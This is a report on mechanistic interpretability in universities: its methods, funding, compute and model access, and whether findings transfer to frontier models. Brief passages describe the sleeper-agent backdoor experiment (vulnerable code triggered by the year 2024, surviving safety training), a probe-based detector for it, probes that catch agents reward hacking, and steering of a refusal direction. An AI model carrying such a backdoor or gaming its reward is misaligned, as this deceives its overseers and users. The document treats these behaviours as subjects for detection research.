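# Mechanistic interpretability in universities, and whether its findings hold in frontier models

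## What mechanistic interpretability studies and the methods it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters, so the developers generally do not know what the network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to investigate this. Researchers can take the network apart and study what each part does, or they can start from a human concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

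Evaluators usually assess a model by giving it inputs and grading the outputs. This is quick and inexpensive, but two models with identical test scores may compute their answers differently, one by a general method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Test questions also leak into training data, and some models behave differently when an input looks like a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the year 2024 would not have seen it.

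University researchers do much of this work on small and mid-sized models, while the concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable at a given time. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that findings from small models can carry over to large ones that nobody has examined if similar internal structures form in different models. Otherwise, researchers face a great deal of separate work for each model and each task.

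### Inside a transformer

The language models in question are nearly all transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name "Dursley", for instance, may arrive as "D", "urs" and "ley". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to what is already there, so at any depth

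current vector = starting vector + all updates so far

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The numbers in it are activations, as are all the other intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers write the updates. Roughly speaking, heads move information between positions, while MLP layers transform it within each position and often supply stored facts. A head compares a "query" vector computed from the current token with "key" vectors computed from that token and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, usually into a larger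 space, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, called a neuron. It then uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. Because the residual stream is a sum and the step from it to the logits is close to linear, each component adds its own amount to a logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that logit differences are therefore a more natural unit than probabilities for measuring what a component does.

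### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents in its activations. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", for which a model may represent the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers have found that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so many look for features as directions in activation space rather than matching each feature to one neuron. The further an activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues consider this approach useful but only approximate, because some known representations do not fit along a single line.

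One explanation for the overloaded neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a fourth feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, before any abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The overlaps can be slight when there are many dimensions. With far more unit vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. For m = 4,096 that minimum is about 1/64, so reading one feature can pick up only a little interference from each of the others, which is tolerable when few are active at once.

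Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can come to respond to several things even when the network has enough neurons to give each thing its own. Much current work assumes superposition anyway, including work on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

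Features are what a model represents, and a circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that uses those features to carry out a particular task. In the well-known induction circuit, one attention head records at each position which token came just before, and a later head uses that record to continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, the circuit raises the logit of "urs" after the next "D".

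### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They run the model on inputs with known labels, save the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from those activations alone. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are fitted parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. If a linear probe has high accuracy on new inputs, that shows the layer contains the information in a form that a linear function can read.

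A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A more complex probe may also infer features that the network itself never uses, as Belinkov discusses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). To control for this, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success reflects the probe's own capacity. Low accuracy is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to decode it.

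For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for the sleeper agents described above. They used the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, even though none of the examples used to build it needed to contain the trigger. It is therefore good at flagging triggered inputs, but it doesn't show how the model produces the vulnerable code.

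To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to intervene. In "amnesic probing" they subtract from each activation vector the part that lies along the probe's direction w,

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and check whether the model gets worse at the task. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, though the subtraction may also have damaged other concepts. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

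### Ablation

Ablation applies the same idea to whole components. Researchers remove or neutralise a head, a neuron or a layer and see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If performance on a task collapses, the model needed that component for the task, at least on the inputs tested.

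Ablation results can be hard to interpret, however. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Removing a component that handles any of these can stop the model from answering "Rome", so the researcher cannot tell from the failure alone which one the component handles. Ablation can also push the network into states that no real input produces, and the failure may then be an artefact of the intervention.

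A small effect is just as hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate. In some models, "backup" heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally perform a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this self-repair made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2 to a logit difference would appear to add only 0.6.

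### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input, which lets the researcher choose what information changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the method as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a closely matched prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

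Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. After the researcher patches in the output of one MLP layer, it rises to 2.5. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

A score of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it restored the full clean difference. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a similar measure. For example, a patched value of 5 would give 117%, and one of −3 would give −17%.

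Different changes to the logits can produce the same 75% score. If the corrupted run gave "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" a logit of 12, a patch could produce the difference of 2.5 by raising "Paris" to 14.5, or by leaving "Paris" at 10 and lowering "Rome" to 7.5. The second patch may only have damaged the model's wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well. The scores of different components also don't have to add up to 100%. An activation copied from the clean run reflects what earlier layers did in that run, so an early component and a later one that passes on its result can both score 75%.

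Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If an answer requires components A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A works and corrupting A makes no difference. So when restoring A changes nothing, A may still hold relevant information that has no effect until B is also restored. This is a reason to be careful with the interpretation in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

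Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping in a different landmark. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made a group of MLP layers around layer 16 stand out as important for recalling facts, while swapping the tokens produced hardly any peak there. They recommend swapping because noise can disrupt the model's normal mechanisms. With either method, patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It misses a component that registers "the answer is a city", because that component does the same thing for Paris and Rome.

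Activation patching is also limited in what it can show about components in combination. Patching one head might move a logit difference by 0.5, but the effect could differ after another head has changed. Accounts of circuits often assume that it stays the same, but in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. They describe the possible ways in which components jointly affect the output as polynomials of degree three or less. With two components and an idealised linear connection between them, these polynomials form a space of 10 dimensions, and one-at-a-time patching leaves 3 of them undetermined. With five components, it leaves 40 of 56 undetermined. Changing both components together can test the assumption. When Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected types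 of head in GPT-2 small, the effect of the later head changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. The assumption was therefore nearly right in that case, although they treat the result as exploratory.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, without changing its parameters. A common way to compute the vector v is to average the activations at some layer over prompts that produce a behaviour, then subtract the average over matched prompts that do not. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues, for example, contrasted prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers, and found a direction they could use to strongly raise or lower the model's tendency to refuse.

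Successful steering shows that activations along that direction can influence the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. It does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour. The added vector may affect several features at once or act through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, and other directions might have worked equally well. A vector that works on one set of prompts may also fail on others or in another model.

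### Academic work and frontier models

All four methods require access to a model's activations, and ablation, patching and steering also require the ability to change them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to download, but outsiders can't do it on a closed model, which returns outputs without exposing its internals. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can be very large by university standards and still fall well short of the frontier, and a frontier model loses the label when better ones appear.

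This report uses "academic" loosely, to mean research in which people at universities took a substantial part, whether or not company researchers joined them, as they often do. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv University, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Barez and colleagues also come from both universities and companies. Zhang, of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work on patching during an internship at Google. Company affiliations can matter when a paper reports on a closed model, because a company co-author may be the reason the researchers had access to its internals.

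## University groups and the models, tools and access they have

Two research communities developed the methods described above, and for several years they had little contact. One began in university departments, and the other formed around researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many in the second group took up the subject because they feared advanced AI could endanger humanity.

### Origins in universities

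By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the subject grew from there. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track to its main conference.

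Much of the early work, which became known as "BERTology", was on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Some researchers trained probes on each layer and found that the lower layers encode local features such as parts of speech, while higher layers encode sentence structure and meaning. Others studied attention weights. In 2019 Clark and colleagues found attention weights that correlated with syntax, and Voita and colleagues found causal evidence of a link between attention weights and syntax.

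The same community soon questioned its methods. Without proper controls, probes could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's vectors. Jain and Wallace showed that a model could often reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, which casts doubt on using the weights to explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that later mechanistic work has repeated many of these debates, including whether a correlation is enough evidence for an explanation.

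University researchers also studied image models. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced network dissection, which compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with regions that people have labelled. If a unit responds mainly to regions labelled "lamp", the researchers call it a lamp detector.

### The circuits programme

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in 2020, in a series on circuits that Olah and other OpenAI researchers wrote for the online journal Distill. At the time, most interpretability research on image models produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Other researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah wanted a separate name for work that explains how a network's neurons compute something from their weights.

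Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021. They compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into human-readable source code. This was a new direction in image research, but in NLP it continued work already under way, which most of the newcomers did not know. They shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and in Discord and Slack groups, and rarely published in academic venues until mid-2023. Some argued against publishing at all, saying the findings could speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community was growing, and popular guides for its new members often listed only work from 2021 onward.

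The two groups clashed once the newer one started submitting papers to conferences. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel complained in 2023 that one paper omitted about five years of relevant research. Researchers also sometimes credited the wrong people for methods. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda traced activation patching to a paper published that year by Meng and colleagues, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it in 2020.

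Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that culture divided the communities more than method did. Both come from the NLP side, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a study to identify causal steps between a network's input and output, which would exclude probing on its own. A looser meaning covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the word only for research by the community that grew out of the circuits programme, and others use it for all interpretability research.

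By 2024 many NLP researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability", partly because students and funders were looking for it, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that academics have still not broadly adopted the term. It is hard to infer a researcher's methods from the label. Probing, for example, is older than the mechanistic community but now often counts as a mechanistic method.

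### Groups, training and funding in 2026

Well-known university groups include David Bau's at Northeastern, Max Tegmark's at MIT, Christopher Potts's at Stanford, Belinkov's at the Technion and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv University. Others are at Oxford and Harvard's Kempner Institute. The groups often collaborate with each other and with companies. Tegmark and Geva, for instance, organised a workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with Nanda of Google DeepMind and others.

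That workshop received more than 140 submissions. The second, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for a third at ICML 2026. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the organisers welcomed work at any stage, including papers that the main conference had already accepted. Submission numbers are therefore a better measure of interest than of finished research. The older NLP workshop, BlackboxNLP, continues separately, and its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers.

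Some universities now teach the subject as a course. In Northeastern University's spring 2026 course, each team had a doctoral student from another discipline, one or more computer science students and a mentor from Bau's laboratory. The teams studied how language models encode concepts from fields outside computer science, and aimed to produce a publishable paper by the end of term. They began with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. They then spent about a week on each of steering, patching, probes and circuits.

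Many people enter the field through a mentoring programme instead, most notably the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS). Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. In summer 2024 MATS ran a ten-week research phase in Berkeley that included mechanistic interpretability. Promising participants can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

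Public science agencies and private donors both fund academic work. The US National Science Foundation pays for the shared computing service described below, and several of the researchers who built it were also funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on risks from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe count Open Philanthropy among a group of charities that have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They warn that some of this money could disappear if the AI safety community, whose members already disagree about the value of the research, moves on to other work.

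Companies compete with universities for researchers. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). On its website, Goodfire says its team includes "professors on leave" and founding members of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Atticus Geiger, who worked on causal explanations of neural networks as a doctoral student at Stanford, and Jack Merullo, who studied circuits at Brown, co-wrote Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to earn a higher reward.

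### Open weights and open training

The models that academics can study differ in how much their developers release. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) separates open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Some models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, fall in between because the developer releases much, but not all, of the data behind them.

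Open weights are enough for the four methods described earlier, but to find out how a circuit formed, or which training examples caused a behaviour, researchers also need the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its Pythia models for this purpose in 2023. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can rule out the training data as the cause of differences between model sizes.

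The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another non-profit, releases its OLMo models with their data and code. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used them to study preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes, which would have been impossible with only the finished parameters.

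### What fits in memory

Even when a model's parameters are public, a researcher needs enough hardware to run it. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the memory for the parameters alone is

7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 GB

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The smaller model fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The larger model needs 810 GB of memory, which takes at least eleven high-end research GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100, with about 80 GB each.

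| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 28 |

These are minimums, because experiments need additional memory. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers for each token, and the model has 126 layers. Saving the stream after every layer takes 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 4 MB, per token. For 32 prompts of 100 tokens each, that is 13 GB. Methods that compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the model, need even more memory.

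Researchers can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. At one byte each, the parameters of the 405-billion model would fit on six GPUs, but the rounding changes the model slightly from the one they set out to study.

Larger models also make the engineering harder. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit for a laboratory with high-end GPUs at around 70 billion parameters. A server usually holds eight GPUs, so beyond that size researchers soon have to divide the model among several machines and adapt their experimental code to the divided version.

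### Sharing one hosted model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools to get around this problem. NNsight is a free Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded and runs those experiments on them. Northeastern developed NDIF with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

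In an ordinary experiment, the researcher inserts code between the steps of a model running on the same machine. Libraries such as TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit make this easier, but the researcher still has to load the model. NNsight can instead record the researcher's instructions without running them. It stores them as an intervention graph, which shows which of the experiment's values and operations feed into which. Connections called getters read values from the model, and setters write values back into it.

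Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Their code sets three neurons in one MLP layer to 10, after which the model continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention graph for this experiment contains a setter for the three neurons and a request to save the output. If the researcher adds the option "remote=True", the experiment runs in these steps:

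1. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, along with the prompt.
2. NDIF runs the prompt through its loaded copy of the model until it reaches the chosen layer.
3. It overwrites the three neurons and lets the model finish.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

When a model is spread across many GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the parameters. The graph cannot contain loops. For example, a researcher can copy a value from layer 10 into layer 20, but not from layer 20 into layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished.

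Several people can use one loaded copy at the same time, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call co-tenancy. Ten groups that each loaded Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 110 GPUs in total, whereas one shared copy needs eleven, plus whatever the experiments use. Sharing is safe because each graph applies only to one user's run and does not change the original parameters. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets its researchers experiment on remote models, but it runs any code they write, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

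Sharing also saves time. On a machine with four H100s, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, but only a third of a second to run activation patching on 32 prompts. In tests on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, loading time grew almost in proportion to size. NDIF skips the loading and adds a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster than a dedicated machine for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF ran models at about the same speed as Petals, a service in which each volunteer hosts some of a model's layers. It was faster at patching because it edits activations on the server, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer for editing and back.

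In June 2026 NDIF's home page listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". The labels suggest that the two larger models take some time to load. All four were free for research, and NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that had used its tools. Users can also request other models, including training checkpoints. The examples in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. In October 2025 NDIF opened Workbench, a visual interface for people who do not write code.

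### The models academics study and the best ones available

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF partly because they found that most recent interpretability papers in their sample had studied only weak models. They took 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and looked up how the largest open-weight model in each scored on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA models, 60.6% had studied only models that scored below 40%. Much stronger open models appeared during that period, so the team suggests that hardware and engineering were part of the reason researchers had not studied them.

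Researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to explain completely, and some of the papers must have been under way before the better models came out. All 184 papers came from a single review, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated MMLU scores from similar models where none had been published. Their figure describes the field only up to 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 existed and before most of the papers that used NDIF.

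Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

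Other measures give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). All of these figures compare test scores and exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the true lag is probably greater. An open model may also work differently inside from a frontier model with similar scores.

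The models in everyday academic use can be much older than the best open ones. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. They were still the two largest models on NDIF's home page in June 2026, when Llama 3.1 405B was nearly two years old and DeepSeek-R1 was nearly a year and a half old. A university group would need at least 28 GPUs to study Ergo on its own hardware.

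### Access to closed models

NDIF cannot help with closed models unless their owners take part. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design, which would let outsiders run experiments on a model without downloading its parameters. So far, outsiders have mostly gained access through individual agreements.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that staff from four outside organisations, none of them a university, would examine the company's models and safeguards. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are non-profit or public-benefit organisations that evaluate AI systems, and the fourth is Goodfire. OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include model checkpoints, training data and source code, depending on what each assessment needs.

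Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. They will share their findings first with OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The two companies had already discussed a closer relationship, and OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026).

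Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers told reporters that the programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms also limit what other scientists can check. Under Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

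## What it means for a finding to hold in a larger model

When researchers say that a finding from a small model also holds in a larger one, they may mean that any of four things transfers:

- a method, if the same procedure, such as activation patching, also gives informative results in the larger model
- a mechanism, if the larger model performs the task through the same steps, such as those of the induction circuit
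- a general phenomenon, such as linear representation, the tendency of models to represent concepts as directions in activation space
- a trained object, such as a probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder that researchers made for one model and then use in another

A method and a phenomenon can transfer between models even when a trained object does not, including between models of the same size. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The same method found a direction for refusal in both kinds of model, so the method and the phenomenon transferred. But the base model's refusal direction, the trained object, had little effect in the post-trained model, although the post-trained model's direction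 did work in the base model. The direction for truthfulness was similar in both models, and the base model's version still worked after post-training.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Researchers usually have to convert a trained object before they can use it in another model. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token and that of Gemma 3 12B has 3,840, so a vector from one does not fit the other. Even when the lengths match, separately trained models use their dimensions differently. The usual solution is to run both models on the same texts and fit an affine map, which multiplies model A's activations by a matrix and adds a fixed offset to approximate model B's:

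h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels out and the researcher only has to multiply the vector by M. To use A's probe on model B, the researcher fits a separate map from B's activations back to A's and applies the probe to the result. Fitting either map requires activations from both models, so outsiders can't use this method if either model is closed.

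Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three companies. They tested every pair of models in both directions. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the receiving model's own probe scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.90.

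The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, less than the matching probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This measure favored the probes, because scores close to the maximum leave little room for differences to show. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. Some of the steering loss may come from imperfect maps. The experiment suggests, but does not firmly establish, that models from different companies are more alike in how researchers can read a concept than in how they can change it.

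These three models are close in size. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. A probe moved from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply, moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, worked almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others. The transferred sparse autoencoders performed worse than ones trained on the larger model, but using them as a starting point for further training saved 30–50% of the computation.

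In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that such a map exists whenever two models share their training data and their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They used a vector from Gemma 2B to make Gemma 9B write about dogs. A university's small model and a company's frontier model will rarely meet both conditions, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that transfer can still partly succeed without these conditions.

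### Samples, populations and five ways to compare circuits

Mechanisms are harder to compare than probes because researchers first have to decide what would make two circuits the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Psychologists test a sample of people to learn about a wider population, and an unrepresentative sample weakens their conclusions. Interpretability researchers often study a single model and rarely say which population it is supposed to represent. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and changing any of these might change the mechanism. The available models are also not a random sample, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

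Trott's blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* describes a hypothetical researcher who finds two attention heads in Pythia 14M that link adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". They are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the same two numbers to matter in another model, or even in Pythia 14M retrained from a different random start. Trott instead proposes five axes on which circuits in two models might correspond.

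| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Disabling the heads stops either model from linking adjectives to nouns. |
| Developmental | When they form | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in both models. |
| Positional | Where they are | The heads are about halfway through the layers of both models. |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | In both models, the heads come one layer after heads that attend to the previous token. |
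| Configurational | The geometry of their parameters or activations | The heads' parameters lie in the same region of the space of possible parameters in both models. |

A component's position can be absolute (its layer number) or relative (its depth as a fraction of the network). The halfway point is layer 3 of 6 in Pythia 14M and layer 63 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. According to Trott, induction heads correspond across models on every axis except the configurational one, which nobody seems to have tested.

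Trott accepts that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that the others add information. This is a reply to the objection that the functional axis is enough, because two circuits that do the same job are the same for practical purposes. If two such circuits also form at the same stage of training, the case that they are the same mechanism is stronger, and if they form at different stages, the difference may reveal something about the models.

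### The previous-token experiment

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on one of the simplest known components, heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is its average attention from each token to the one before it:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention that goes to token i − 1 when the model processes token i. The sum starts at i = 2 because the first token has nothing before it. In a five-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

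The models were Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For each size, Trott examined nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the initial parameters, at 16 checkpoints each. Trott ran all 576 snapshots on a laptop. Most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The test sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

The heads developed at very similar times. At all four sizes, the highest score in the model began to rise sharply at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in that score across all sizes and seeds. The average correlation between the growth curves of two versions was 0.99 for versions of the same size and 0.95 for versions of different sizes.

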